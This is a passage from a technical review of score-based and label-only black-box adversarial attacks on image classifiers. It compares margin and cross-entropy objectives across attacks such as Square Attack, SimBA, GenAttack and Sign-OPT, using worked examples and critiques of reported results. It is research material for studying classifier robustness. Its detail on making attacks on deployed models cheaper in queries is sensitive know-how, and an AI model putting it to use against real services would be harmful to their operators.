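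This trade-off complicates the early comparison by Bhagoji and colleagues, who needed much larger probes for cross-entropy than for the logit margin. Any difference in success between the two attacks at those settings could come from the objective itself, the cruder slope estimates that larger probes give, or both. An attacker facing a real service would suffer from both problems, but a test of the objective alone would need equally accurate gradients for both objectives.

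### What normalisation leaves in place

With more than two classes, cross-entropy and the margin also differ in direction. Yang and colleagues derive the weight that cross-entropy gives to each logit. Since the wrong classes' probabilities add up to $1 - p_y$, their result can be written as

$$\nabla \log p_y = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\, \nabla (z_y - z_k).$$

The cross-entropy gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of all the logit margins, one for each wrong class. For the cat photograph, the weights add up to 0.23, of which lynx has 77 per cent, fox 17 and sofa 6. The logit margin would give lynx all the weight. So when one rival leads clearly, the two objectives produce similar steps once the attacker normalises their length. In a 1,000-class problem, the strongest rival might have a probability of 0.01 while 998 others share 0.09. It would then get only a tenth of the weight, and the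 two gradients could point in very different directions.

Cross-entropy can partly correct this spread by itself, because a rival class that gains probability also gains weight. Yang and colleagues tested this with white-box attacks on VGG16 and ResNet-50. As the attacks progressed, nearly all the successful images ended in one of the wrong classes that had ranked highest a step earlier. They looked back only one step, so this is weak evidence that an early leader stays ahead.

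More recent evidence on gradient-estimation attacks is indirect. Tariolle and Yger found that one such attack, Bandits, gained nothing from settling on one wrong class, but they did not compare cross-entropy with a margin objective in Bandits.

Some attacks that estimate gradients depend only on how the objective ranks points. SignHunter, the attack in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019), estimates only the signs of the gradient's components. It scores a pattern of signs by how much the objective changes when the attacker steps along it. When two patterns share the same starting image and step size, choosing the better one only requires comparing the objective at two points. True-class probability and cross-entropy would again lead to the same choice.

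### Rank and proportional selection

Evolutionary methods test a population of candidates and combine the better ones. In rank-based selection, each candidate's weight depends only on its rank, so any strictly increasing change to the objective leaves the weights the same. CMA-ES, a widely used evolution strategy, works this way. In proportional selection, the weight depends on the objective's value. NES belongs to this group because it multiplies each random direction by the objective's value at the point sampled in that direction.

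Consensus-based optimisation also uses values. It moves the candidates towards a weighted average of their positions, where each candidate has weight $\exp(-\alpha f)$ and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the better ones count. Here are the weights of three candidates, with $\alpha = 1$ and the same two-class model as before:

| Logit margin | Weight by rank (example) | Exponential weight, logit margin | Exponential weight, probability margin |
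|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 9.9 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 10.0 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

On the probability scale, selection barely favors better candidates. The attacker would need an $\alpha$ of about 6,400 to give the best candidate the same advantage over the worst as on the logit scale. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the best candidate counts, and the method again depends only on how the candidates are ranked.

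*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* adjusts $\alpha$ during the search, which reduces this sensitivity. In its targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the following methods all used the same cross-entropy objective and always succeeded within 10,000 queries. Consensus-based optimisation took 494 queries on average, a simplified CMA-ES took 840 and NES took 1,823. Consensus hopping, a variant that samples around a single point as NES does but uses exponential weights, took 1,833. The weighting rule made almost no difference between NES and consensus hopping because their samples lay very close together, and an exponential is nearly a straight line over a small range. The much larger gap between NES and consensus-based optimisation must come from other parts of the search, such as how the population moves. In targeted attacks on ImageNet,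 consensus-based optimisation did worst.

Bayesian optimisation instead fits a statistical model to all the objective values seen so far and uses it to choose the next query. *GRAPE* (2026) applies this approach to MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2,000 queries. It models the logit margin, which is probably easier to model than the S-shaped curve of a probability margin.

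## Does a margin objective save queries in untargeted attacks?

A margin objective probably saves queries in untargeted random-search attacks, though the direct evidence is thin. Tariolle and Yger ran the clearest test, in a study that the French machine-learning conference CAp accepted as a poster in 2026. They ran Square Attack on ResNet-50 with a budget of 15,000 iterations, and it fooled the network on 85.0 per cent of images with a cross-entropy objective and 98.7 per cent with a margin. The gain came from images that are hard to attack. On four of the five ordinary networks in the study, cross-entropy already succeeded every time.

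### Class drift

An attacker who minimises the true-class probability accepts any change that lowers it, whichever classes gain. But the attack succeeds only when a single wrong class overtakes the true one. Tariolle and Yger use the term class drift for a search that moves among rival classes without committing to one. The cat photograph could drift like this, with cat losing probability at every step:

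| | Cat | Lynx | Fox | Sofa | Probability margin | Log-probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.774 | 0.173 | 0.039 | 0.014 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| Step 1 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 1.03 |
| Step 2 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 1.24 |
| Step 3 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 1.23 |

The probability of cat has fallen by more than 0.2, but the most probable other class is now less probable than at the start. An attacker who uses the log-probability margin would reject steps 2 and 3, because both score worse than step 1, and would keep looking for changes that raise the probability of lynx. The probability margin falls at every step, so an attacker who uses it would accept all three.

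The room for drift grows with the number of classes. The true class can't lose first place while its probability is above 1/2, and with $K$ classes it must lose first place once its probability is below $1/K$. Between those two values, the result depends on how the wrong classes share the remaining probability. That range runs from 0.5 down to 0.25 with four classes, and from 0.5 down to 0.001 with ImageNet's 1,000.

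The margin uses whichever rival class leads at each query, so the rival can still change during the search, and Tariolle and Yger's claim that a margin avoids drift by construction is a little too strong. But the logarithmic scale does make it worthwhile to build up a leading rival. Doubling a small rival's probability lowers the margin by 0.69, while a drop in the true class's probability from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers it by only 0.12.

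### The Square Attack ablation

Andriushchenko and colleagues kept the default margin in all their own ablations of Square Attack, so they never compared it with another untargeted objective.

Tariolle and Yger made that comparison with a per-pixel bound of 8/255. They also tested each objective with their own method, opportunistic target selection, which picks the leading wrong class early in the search and targets it from then on. Each iteration of Square Attack takes one query.

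| Objective | Success rate | Mean iterations | Median iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 85.0% | 2,601 | 335 |
| Cross-entropy, target picked early | 98.0% | 1,791 | 756 |
| Cross-entropy, target known in advance | 99.0% | 1,865 | 640 |
| Margin | 98.7% | 1,453 | 366 |
| Margin, target picked early | 98.7% | 1,583 | 396 |

The medians cover only successful runs, and this survivor bias gives cross-entropy a slightly lower median than the margin. Cross-entropy succeeded on 85 per cent of its images, so by its median of 335 iterations it had succeeded on about 42 per cent of all its images. The margin had succeeded on about 49 per cent by its median of 366 iterations. The medians are therefore not evidence that cross-entropy is faster on easy images.

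The size of the saving depends on whether the means include failed attacks, which Tariolle and Yger don't state for this experiment. If they count each failure at the full budget, the margin's mean is 44 per cent lower than cross-entropy's. If they exclude failures, counting each one at 15,000 iterations gives means of about 4,460 for cross-entropy and 1,630 for the margin, so the margin's is 63 per cent lower.

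The objectives also seem to have been tested on different numbers of images. The margin's success rate of 98.7 per cent can't come from one run on each of 100 images. It fits 74 successes out of 75, and the statistical test that compares the two margin rows has a sample size of 74. The three cross-entropy rows fit 100 images. If the 75 images are a subset of the 100, cross-entropy's success rate on them could be anywhere from 80 to 100 per cent, depending on how many of its 15 failures they include. With two random samples and equally good objectives, the margin would come out this far ahead only about once in a thousand trials, so its advantage is probably real, but 13.7 percentage points is a rough estimate of it.

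### Picking a target early

Opportunistic target selection gives a second, less direct test of whether drift wastes queries. The attacker briefly runs an ordinary untargeted attack, picks the wrong class with the highest probability as a permanent target, and spends the rest of the budget raising that class's probability. In the main experiments, the attacker switched once the same class had led for a set number of accepted steps in a row (10 for SimBA and 8 for Square Attack). Switching at a fixed iteration worked equally well, and any iteration between the 5th and the 500th gave statistically indistinguishable results.

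SimBA suits this test because its usual objective is the true-class probability. Its fixed directions here were waves from the discrete cosine transform. After the switch, the attacker keeps a change if the target's probability rises, and the rest of the attack stays the same.

Tariolle and Yger ran SimBA, Square Attack with cross-entropy, and the gradient-estimation attack Bandits on 100 images per network. The budget was 10,000 iterations for SimBA and Square Attack and 5,000 for Bandits. Each pair below gives the success rate of the plain attack, then the rate with an early target:

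| Network | SimBA | Square Attack, cross-entropy | Bandits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77% → 78% | 100% → 100% | 47% → 46% |
| ResNet-18 | 85% → 90% | 100% → 100% | 37% → 35% |
| VGG-16 | 84% → 85% | 100% → 100% | 49% → 41% |
| ResNet-50 | 43% → 70% | 81% → 94% | 25% → 24% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46% → 52% | 100% → 100% | 28% → 24% |

The gains on ResNet-50 are large, and they remained when Tariolle and Yger repeated the SimBA and Square Attack runs with five random seeds and a budget of 15,000 iterations. They also ran each attack against the class that the plain attack had ended up in, which no real attacker could know beforehand. This gave 70 per cent for SimBA and 95 per cent for Square Attack on ResNet-50, almost the same as picking the target early.

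The attacker doesn't need to find that exact class. SimBA and Square Attack picked it in about 35 to 75 per cent of runs, depending on the network. But targeting a random wrong class cut success on ResNet-50 to 14 per cent for SimBA and 53 per cent for Square Attack, well below the plain attacks. Targeting the most probable wrong class on the unaltered image from the start worked nearly as well as the usual early switch. SimBA's success rate was 79 per cent this way and 80 per cent with the switch, while Square Attack's was 96 per cent both ways. So the first query provides most of the information needed to choose a good target.

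Tariolle and Yger describe their method as a substitute for a margin, and a short identity supports them. For a target $t$,

$$-\log p_t = (z_y - z_t) - \log p_y.$$

The left side is the cross-entropy objective after the switch. The first term on the right is the logit margin between the true class and the target. The second term is close to zero while the model is confident in the true class, so early in the search the attacker is in effect minimising the margin against one fixed class. The second term grows as the true class loses probability. If the target's probability doesn't rise, this growth cancels the drop in the margin, so moving probability from the true class to other classes doesn't improve the objective.

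If this account is right, picking a target early shouldn't help an attack that already uses a margin, and it didn't. Mean iterations rose from 1,453 to 1,583, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

Tariolle and Yger also count Bandits as support, arguing that gradient estimation already gives the search a direction, so a fixed target adds nothing. That evidence is weaker because Bandits did unusually badly in their runs. It fooled ResNet-50 on 25 per cent of images, compared with a 98.6 per cent success rate in tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who used a bound of 0.05 and 10,000 queries. The looser bound and larger budget explain some of the gap. But *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) reports 91.3 per cent success for Bandits on Inception v3 at a bound of 0.03, almost the same as Tariolle and Yger's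 8/255, after retuning the attack's settings for that bound. Poor tuning in Tariolle and Yger's runs could therefore have hidden a benefit from an early target.

### Where the saving shrinks

There are few queries to save on networks that are easy to attack. In the runs by Tariolle and Yger, Square Attack with cross-entropy needed fewer than 100 iterations on AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, with or without an early target. ViT-B/16 is a partial exception, because picking a target early significantly changed its iteration counts even though success was already at 100 per cent. Over all five networks, the censored mean for Square Attack fell from 1,076 iterations to 759 with an early target, mostly because failures became successes. For SimBA it fell by only 4.8 per cent, from 5,426 to 5,164. The images that SimBA newly solved probably still used much of the budget.

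Most of the evidence therefore comes from ResNet-50, and the ResNet-50 in the newer study seems to have been hard to attack. Square Attack with a margin failed there on 1.3 per cent of images and had a median of 366 queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the same attack failed on 0.3 per cent and had a median of 213, even though their bound of 4/255 was half the newer study's and should have made the attack harder. The two groups probably attacked differently trained versions of the network. If so, the saving may depend as much on training as on architecture.

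Targeting brought no significant benefit on two networks trained on adversarial examples. SimBA succeeded on 22 to 28 per cent of 50 images and Square Attack on 56 to 70 per cent, whether the attack was untargeted, picked a target early or was given a good target in advance. Tariolle and Yger attribute this to how difficulty was spread across the images. On the robust ResNet-50, the attack either succeeded within 100 iterations or failed throughout the whole budget on most images, and an early target mainly helps with the 9 or 10 in between. This experiment tested targeting rather than the margin itself, so it only suggests that a margin would gain little over cross-entropy on such models.

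All these experiments used ImageNet. Tariolle and Yger expect smaller benefits with fewer classes, since the probability removed from the true class can spread over fewer alternatives. They suggest testing CIFAR-10 next, which has ten classes. There, the true class must lose first place once its probability falls below 0.1, so a search that only lowers that probability can't continue for nearly as long without causing a misclassification.

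### Logits, probabilities and the untested case

The margin in the ablation was a difference between logits, which an attacker can also recover from unrounded probabilities. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) also used a margin in its untargeted SimBA attacks. A margin can need less information than a target fixed early, because it requires only the two highest probabilities, while the target may drop off the list that a service returns.

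The ablation provides less evidence about the plain probability margin, $p_y - p_r$. When $p_r$ is small, this margin depends mostly on $p_y$, so random search makes nearly the same decisions as with cross-entropy. The attack's success rate with this margin would probably fall between the two that Tariolle and Yger measured, and closer to the cross-entropy rate on models that spread small probabilities over many classes. Testing this directly would only require rerunning Square Attack on the same images and seeds with this margin as a third objective.

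### Evidence from other attacks

Comparing whole attacks can't settle the question, because they differ in search method as well as objective. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* divides the image into blocks, decides for each block whether to raise or lower its pixels by the full bound, and then repeats this with smaller blocks. It uses cross-entropy throughout. On Inception v3, with a bound of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, it succeeded on 98.5 per cent of images and took 722 queries on average. Square Attack, which uses a margin, succeeded on 99.7 per cent and took 197. The objective may account for some of that difference, but single-colour squares alone made a larger relative difference in Square Attack's ablation. Class drift evidently didn't prevent a well-designed search from succeeding with cross-entropy on this network.

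*Sparse-RS* (2020) also combines random search with a margin in untargeted sparse attacks, which change only a limited number of pixels. That choice shows what its designers preferred, but not how many queries the margin saves.

Recent work on evolutionary attacks has focused more on the optimiser than on the objective. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026) compared several evolutionary algorithms and related methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. All used the same objective, the log-probability of the true class plus a penalty on the size of the change. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation bound mattered most. Almost every attack failed at 0.01, while most methods fooled the classifier on more than half of the images at 0.1 and 0.2. The study can't show whether a margin would have changed the ranking of the optimisers.

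Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, compared two objectives for an evolutionary algorithm that searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that a classifier gets wrong. The first was the highest probability assigned to any class, and the second was the gap between the two highest probabilities plus the probability of the true class. With the second objective, the share of generated images that fooled the classifier rose from 24 to 35 per cent on MNIST and from 58 to 75 per cent on CIFAR-10.

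These figures are weak evidence about query savings because they include images the algorithm generated after its first success, so they don't measure how many queries a success takes. The second objective also isn't a true margin, because its gap is positive whichever class leads. Once the classifier is wrong, the gap term favours a tie over a confident mistake. The improvement may come entirely from the added true-class term, which the first objective lacks.

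The results do show that an objective that doesn't specify a target class can spread probability over several classes. When the generator was making aeroplanes, the first objective produced 305,578 misclassified images, and the predicted class held more than half the probability in only 27 per cent of them. The second objective produced 358,333 misclassified images, and the predicted class held more than half the probability in 74 per cent.

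## Why do some targeted attacks use cross-entropy instead?

Cross-entropy loses its main drawback, class drift, once the attacker names a target. Minimising the target's cross-entropy raises the probability of that class, and the attack is certain to have succeeded once that probability exceeds one half. The margin becomes harder to use because it compares the target only with the most probable other class, although the target must become more probable than every other class. Andriushchenko and colleagues switched Square Attack to cross-entropy for targeted attacks for roughly this reason. They published no table comparing the two objectives, so the case for switching rests mostly on reasoning and on their remark about what they saw.

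### One rival or all of them

Having several rivals with nearly equal scores helps an untargeted attacker and hurts a targeted one. To see how much, suppose that $m$ rivals tie for the highest score, and that a small random change to the image shifts each of their logits and the logit of the class named in the objective by independent amounts from the same symmetric distribution.

The untargeted margin improves if at least one of the $m$ rivals gains on the true class, which happens with probability $m/(m+1)$. The targeted margin improves only if the target gains on all $m$ rivals, which happens with probability $1/(m+1)$. The target's cross-entropy improves if the target gains more than the rivals do on average, which happens with probability $1/2$ for any number of rivals.

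| Tied rivals | Untargeted margin improves | Targeted margin improves | Targeted cross-entropy improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 99 | 99% | 1% | 50% |

Real class scores don't move independently. The scores for cat and lynx probably rise and fall together, so nine close rivals may behave more like three. The table also counts accepted changes rather than queries saved, and an accepted change may not bring the target's score any closer to the leader's.

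Ties are rare at the start of an attack, when the true class usually leads by a wide margin. They become likely once the attacker has lowered the true class's probability to the level of the classes below it.

### An example with four logits

Suppose three classes, A, B and C, have logits of 5, 4.9 and 1, and the target class has a logit of 2. The attacker considers two changes. Change 1 lowers A's logit slightly but raises C's a lot, and change 2 lowers only B's.

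| | A | B | C | Target | Logit margin | Cross-entropy | Target's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.0 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.68 | 2.5% |
| Change 1 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.85 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.00 | 1.8% |
| Change 2 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.17 | 4.2% |

A random search that uses the logit margin would accept change 1, which increases the number of strong rivals to the target from two to three. It would reject change 2, which reduces that number from two to one, because the margin stays at 3.0. With cross-entropy, the search would reject change 1 and accept change 2.

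In the same example, lowering only the leading class, A, from 5 to 0 would improve the margin by just 0.1, because B would then lead at 4.9, while cross-entropy would fall from 3.68 to 2.98.

The probability margin does even worse here. It starts at 0.48 and falls to 0.31 after change 1, but rises to 0.80 after change 2, because most of the probability that B loses goes to A. An attacker using this margin would therefore treat removing a rival as a large setback.

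The two logarithmic objectives differ by a single term. Write $r$ for the leading rival and $M$ for the targeted log-probability margin. Then

$$-\log p_t = M - \log p_r.$$

The extra term, $-\log p_r$, is small when the leader holds nearly all the probability and grows as the rivals become more equal. It is 0.68 at the start of the example, 1.10 after change 1 and 0.17 after change 2.

Cross-entropy can also rank candidates wrongly in a targeted attack, mostly near the end of the search. Suppose one candidate gives the target a probability of 0.40 and its strongest rival 0.50, while another gives the target 0.35 and its two rivals 0.36 and 0.29. Cross-entropy ranks the first candidate higher, but the second needs only a tiny change to succeed, and the margin correctly ranks it higher. An attacker could start with cross-entropy and switch to the margin once the target is close to being the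 most probable class, but it is an open question whether that would save queries.

### What the Square Attack supplement reports

Andriushchenko and colleagues first tried the obvious targeted version of their margin, the highest competing score minus the target's score, and found that it used queries inefficiently. They suspected that the class with the highest competing score changes between iterations, so that successive changes to the image tend to cancel. They noticed the effect particularly on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

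Square Attack rejects any square that raises the margin, but a new square can cover an earlier one and undo some of its effect. If the earlier square lowered B and the new one lowers A, the attack accepts the new square as long as the highest rival falls, even if B partly rises again. Rejected changes could explain the inefficiency just as well, because an attack that uses the margin rejects steps such as change 2 above, which lower a rival that isn't currently the highest. The supplement doesn't report how often the highest rival changed, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

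Other evidence suggests that squares do disturb the order of the classes. When Tariolle and Yger picked a target early in untargeted attacks, it was the strongest rival class on the unaltered image in every SimBA run but in only 64 per cent of Square Attack runs. They attribute the difference to the size of the changes, since SimBA's small steps leave the ranking intact and random squares disrupt it. If so, changes in the leading class should cause more problems for a targeted margin in Square Attack than in SimBA.

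With cross-entropy, Square Attack did well under the per-pixel bound. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 on 1,000 images, with a random target for each image and a limit of 100,000 queries:

| Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 7.5% | 25,341 | 18,053 |
| SignHunter | 1.1% | 8,814 | 5,481 |
| Parsimonious attack | 0.0% | 7,184 | 5,116 |
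| CMA-ES attack | 0.0% | 6,662 | 4,692 |
| Square Attack, cross-entropy | 0.0% | 4,584 | 2,859 |

They ran SignHunter on 100 images and copied the other three baselines from an earlier paper. The table shows that a targeted random search with cross-entropy can work well, but it has no result for a targeted margin, which might have needed 5,000 queries or 50,000. Square Attack's targeted mean is about 23 times its untargeted mean of 197 queries on the same network. That ratio doesn't isolate the difficulty of targeting, because the targeted version also changed the objective and started with smaller squares, covering 1 per cent of the pixels instead of 5.

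Despite the change of objective, Square Attack failed more often than Bandits or SimBA under the Euclidean bound. On 200 images with a limit of 60,000 queries, it failed on 33.5 per cent, compared with 24.5 per cent for Bandits and 25.5 per cent for SimBA. Its successful attacks used the fewest queries on average, at 19,794. If each failure is counted as 60,000 queries, Bandits has the lowest average, at about 30,200, followed by Square Attack at about 33,300 and SimBA at about 38,100.

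### GenAttack's fitness function

Some objectives look like margins but rank candidates exactly as cross-entropy does. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, describe a genetic algorithm for targeted attacks that keeps a population of altered images and breeds new ones from the better members. Its fitness function, which it maximises, is

$$F = \log p_t - \log \sum_{k \neq t} p_k.$$

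This is the target's log-probability minus the logarithm of everything else. But the probabilities add up to 1, so the sum is $1 - p_t$, and the formula becomes

$$F = \log \frac{p_t}{1 - p_t}.$$

The fitness depends only on the target class's probability and rises with it. A true margin also depends on the largest probability among the other classes.

Alzantot and colleagues say they considered using the target's score directly, but found it more efficient to also reward lowering the other classes' probabilities. Because probabilities sum to one, raising the target's probability already lowers the others' total by the same amount. Most of the improvement probably came from taking logarithms, which they recommend for numerical stability.

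The logarithm affects the search because GenAttack selects parents with probability proportional to $\exp(F/\tau)$, where $F$ is the fitness and $\tau$ controls how strongly selection favours fitter members. With $\tau = 1$, an image whose target probability is 0.02 is 2.02 times as likely to become a parent as one with 0.01. The factor would be 2.00 if the fitness were $\log p_t$, and 1.01 if it were $p_t$ itself, which would make selection almost random. $F$ and $\log p_t$ give noticeably different factors only near the end of an attack. For example, with target probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, the factor is 2.67 for $F$ and 2.00 for $\log p_t$.

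The published rule for combining two parents also uses fitness values. It gives the first parent a share $F_1/(F_1+F_2)$ of the child's pixel values. Until the attack succeeds, $p_t$ is at most one half, so the fitness is never positive and the worse parent gets the larger share. For example, a parent with fitness −2 would contribute 25 per cent and one with fitness −6 would contribute 75 per cent. The formula may have been meant to use the selection probabilities, which are positive and would favour the better parent.

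GenAttack needed 237 times fewer queries than ZOO on Inception-v3, and more than 2,000 times fewer on MNIST and CIFAR-10. ZOO uses a targeted margin, but this comparison doesn't isolate the margin's effect, because ZOO also estimates gradients one pixel value at a time, while GenAttack doesn't estimate them at all.

### Attacks that keep the targeted margin

ZOO and the later attack by Zhao and colleagues both keep a targeted hinge on log-probabilities, and both try to keep the change to the image small. The hinge's floor suits that goal. Cross-entropy has no floor, so an attack using it might distort the image more just to gain unnecessary confidence. This may be partly why cross-entropy produced larger distortions than the logit hinge in Carlini and Wagner's white-box comparison.

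These attackers still need extra queries when the leading class changes. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, each gradient estimate used 20 random directions and therefore took 21 queries. The probes lie close together, so they usually share the same leading class, and the resulting step lowers that class relative to the target. If another class then leads, the attacker needs 21 more queries to estimate how to lower it.

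For targeted attacks, *You Only Query Once* uses the gap between the true class and the target as its objective, even when another class leads. This keeps the search direction steady when the leading class changes, but the sign of the gap no longer shows whether the attack has worked. If A is the true class in the four-logit example and its logit falls from 5 to 1, the gap falls from 3 to −1, but B still leads the target by 2.9. When the attacker doesn't know the true class, the paper recommends using the highest-scoring class other than the target instead, which gives the ordinary margin.

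### What direct comparisons exist

Many attackers use a margin for untargeted attacks and cross-entropy for targeted ones. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which borrows gradients from a substitute model, does so. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) also replaces its margin with the target's log-probability, noting that targeted attacks often use it. Several leading attacks therefore depart from the general formula that Zheng and colleagues give for score-based attacks, which uses a margin for both goals. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2022) lists both objectives as options for a targeted attacker.

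This custom makes the published numbers hard to use, because the attack's goal and objective change together. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song et al., 2022) does compare objectives directly for targeted attacks. In a test on VGG-19 with 100 images, a margin and cross-entropy performed similarly, and the paper uses the margin because its sign shows whether an attack has succeeded.

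However, their test is weak evidence about a search guided only by returned probabilities. They varied the objective on 20 substitute models, whose exact gradients they could compute, and queried the real target only to adjust each substitute's weight. In their main experiments, they typically needed about three queries per image, so the attack had little opportunity to waste queries on a changing leader.

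Research on transfer attacks favours larger margins because the images must fool a network other than the substitute model used to make them. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports that targeted cross-entropy soon stops widening the gap between the target and the other classes on the substitute model. Raising the target's logit directly kept the gap growing and made the images more likely to fool another network. A score-based attacker who stops at the first success does not need the extra gap.

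Apparently nobody has published a score-based comparison that changes only the targeted objective and keeps the search, images, targets and random seeds the same. Tariolle and Yger came closest when they ran Square Attack with cross-entropy towards a class chosen in advance, but they didn't run a targeted margin towards the same class. The comparison would need only a one-line change to Square Attack.

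### When the choice should matter less

The difference between the objectives should shrink as the number of classes falls. With $K$ classes, the leading rival has at least $1/K$ of the probability, so the extra term $-\log p_r$ can't exceed $\log K$, which is 6.9 for ImageNet and 2.3 for CIFAR-10. With two classes, as in untargeted attacks, random search makes the same decisions with either objective. Carlini and Wagner's targeted logit margin always succeeded on their ten-class problems, although they had exact gradients.

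The number of classes may have little effect on targeted attacks that use cross-entropy. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* reports targeted results for Square Attack, presumably with its usual cross-entropy objective, under the same Euclidean bound on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The average success rate over four network designs was 94 per cent with ten classes and 91 per cent with a hundred. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, success rates were only 49 to 70 per cent, but the images, networks and bound were also different. Repeating the CIFAR runs with a targeted margin would show whether adding classes lowers its success rate more than it does for cross-entropy.

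The two objectives also nearly agree while the true class remains by far the most likely. If it keeps at least 90 per cent of the probability, the extra term stays below 0.11, and the objectives disagree only about candidates that are almost equally good. This holds for much of the search when the target is already the second most likely class, like lynx in the cat photograph. If the target is sofa, lynx or fox may become the most likely class once the probability of cat falls.

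Targets chosen at random on ImageNet are mostly difficult. In a sample of 100 images, Cai and colleagues found that the most probable wrong class had an average probability of 0.08, while the targets in a standard benchmark set averaged about 0.00001. Andriushchenko and colleagues drew their targets at random from 1,000 classes, so a targeted margin was likely to do badly. An attacker who can choose a plausible target would probably see a smaller difference between the margin and cross-entropy.

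## How many queries do probabilities save compared with labels alone?

On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of BlackboxBench, the best label-only attacks on ResNet-50 needed, on average, about 1.5 to 4 times as many queries as the best attack that reads probabilities. These figures exclude attacks that use a substitute model. The ratio is rough because the two kinds of attack were designed for different goals.

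### Why a label gives no direction

Suppose a service returns only the label "cat" for the cat photograph. A change that lowers the probability of cat from 0.774 to 0.60 gets the same answer as one that raises it to 0.90. The attacker could still compute a margin by giving the returned label a probability of 1 and every other class 0, but it would be 1 for every failed candidate and −1 for every success. Random search would find no improvement to keep until a candidate succeeded. Gradient estimation would almost always give a slope of zero, because a small probe rarely changes the label (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018, *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*).

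This is why most label-only attackers start from an image that the model already misclassifies and work back towards the original. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, notes that a targeted attacker usually needs a real image of the target class to start from. A score-based attacker needs only the original image.

### Minimising the distance to the boundary

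Cheng and colleagues turn labels into a continuous objective by searching over directions. For an original image $x_0$ and a direction $\theta$, the objective is the shortest distance along that direction at which the label changes:

$$g(\theta) = \min\left\{\lambda > 0 : \text{label}\left(x_0 + \lambda \frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\right) \neq y\right\}$$

For a targeted attack, the condition is that the label equals $t$. The attack has five steps:

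1. Choose a starting direction, for example from the original towards an image of another class. The label must then change somewhere between the two images.
2. Move along that direction in equal steps until the label changes.
3. Find the boundary by binary search: query the midpoint of the last step, keep the half in which the label changes, and repeat until the interval is short enough.
4. Alter the direction slightly in 20 random ways and measure the distance to the boundary along each.
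5. Use the differences in distance to estimate a gradient, turn the direction so that the distance shrinks, and return to step 4.

The gradient estimate uses the same formula as in a score-based attack, with the distance in place of the margin. It works because a small change of direction usually changes the distance only a little. The distance can vary smoothly even when the model's scores change in jumps. Cheng and colleagues used this to attack gradient-boosted decision trees, which have no useful gradients even for a white-box attacker.

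### What one evaluation costs

Evaluating a margin takes one query, while measuring the distance to the decision boundary takes several. After the first measurement, the attacker starts each new search from the previous distance and moves outwards or inwards by 1 per cent at a time until the label changes. Suppose the previous distance was 5 and the attacker wants an accuracy of 0.001. One query at 5 and one at 5.05 may be enough to show that the boundary lies between them. That interval is 0.05 wide, and halving it six times, with one query each time, narrows it to about 0.0008, for a total of eight queries.

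| | Margin | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluation | 1 query | 8 queries |
| One gradient estimate from 20 directions | 21 queries | 168 queries |
| Gradient estimates within 10,000 queries | 476 | 59 |

The actual number of queries is higher, since the boundary may have moved by more than 1 per cent, and Cheng and colleagues also use queries to choose the length of each step.

Each further halving of the error takes one more query. The attacker needs the error to be small because the estimate divides differences in distance by 0.005, the size of the change in direction. An error of 0.001 in a distance can therefore become an error of 0.2 in the estimated slope.

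### Cheaper tests at the boundary

The oldest label-only attack in wide use, the Boundary Attack of 2017, takes a random walk near the boundary instead of measuring distances along new directions. Each proposal moves the image sideways and then slightly towards the original, and the attacker keeps it if the model still misclassifies the image. A proposal takes few queries, but most proposals make little progress. With about 125,000 queries per image on ResNet-50, Cheng and colleagues reached an average Euclidean distortion of 4.7, compared with 6.0 for the Boundary Attack. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack reached 1.9.

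HopSkipJump, a later attack, queries random points around an image on the boundary. It gives directions that lead to a wrong label a positive weight and all others a negative weight. The weighted average approximates the direction that leads most directly away from the true class. The attack moves the image in that direction, then uses a binary search to bring it back to the boundary at a point closer to the original.

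Sign-OPT, a successor to the attack by Cheng and colleagues, replaces most of the binary searches with single queries, each of which tests a new direction at the old distance. If the model misclassifies that point, the boundary is normally closer along the new direction; otherwise it is farther away. Twenty directions then need 20 queries instead of about 160, but the attacker learns only the sign of each change in distance. In untargeted attacks on BlackboxBench's ResNet-50 under a Euclidean bound, Sign-OPT succeeded on every image, while the older attack succeeded on 76 per cent.

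RayS uses a similar test for per-pixel bounds. It considers only directions that raise or lower every pixel value by the same amount. It runs a binary search only after a single query shows that a new direction is better than the current best. Like Square Attack, it searches using only comparisons. Suya and colleagues conclude that random search gives the best label-only results under a per-pixel bound, while gradient estimation tends to do better when the goal is the smallest change.

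### A score built from labels

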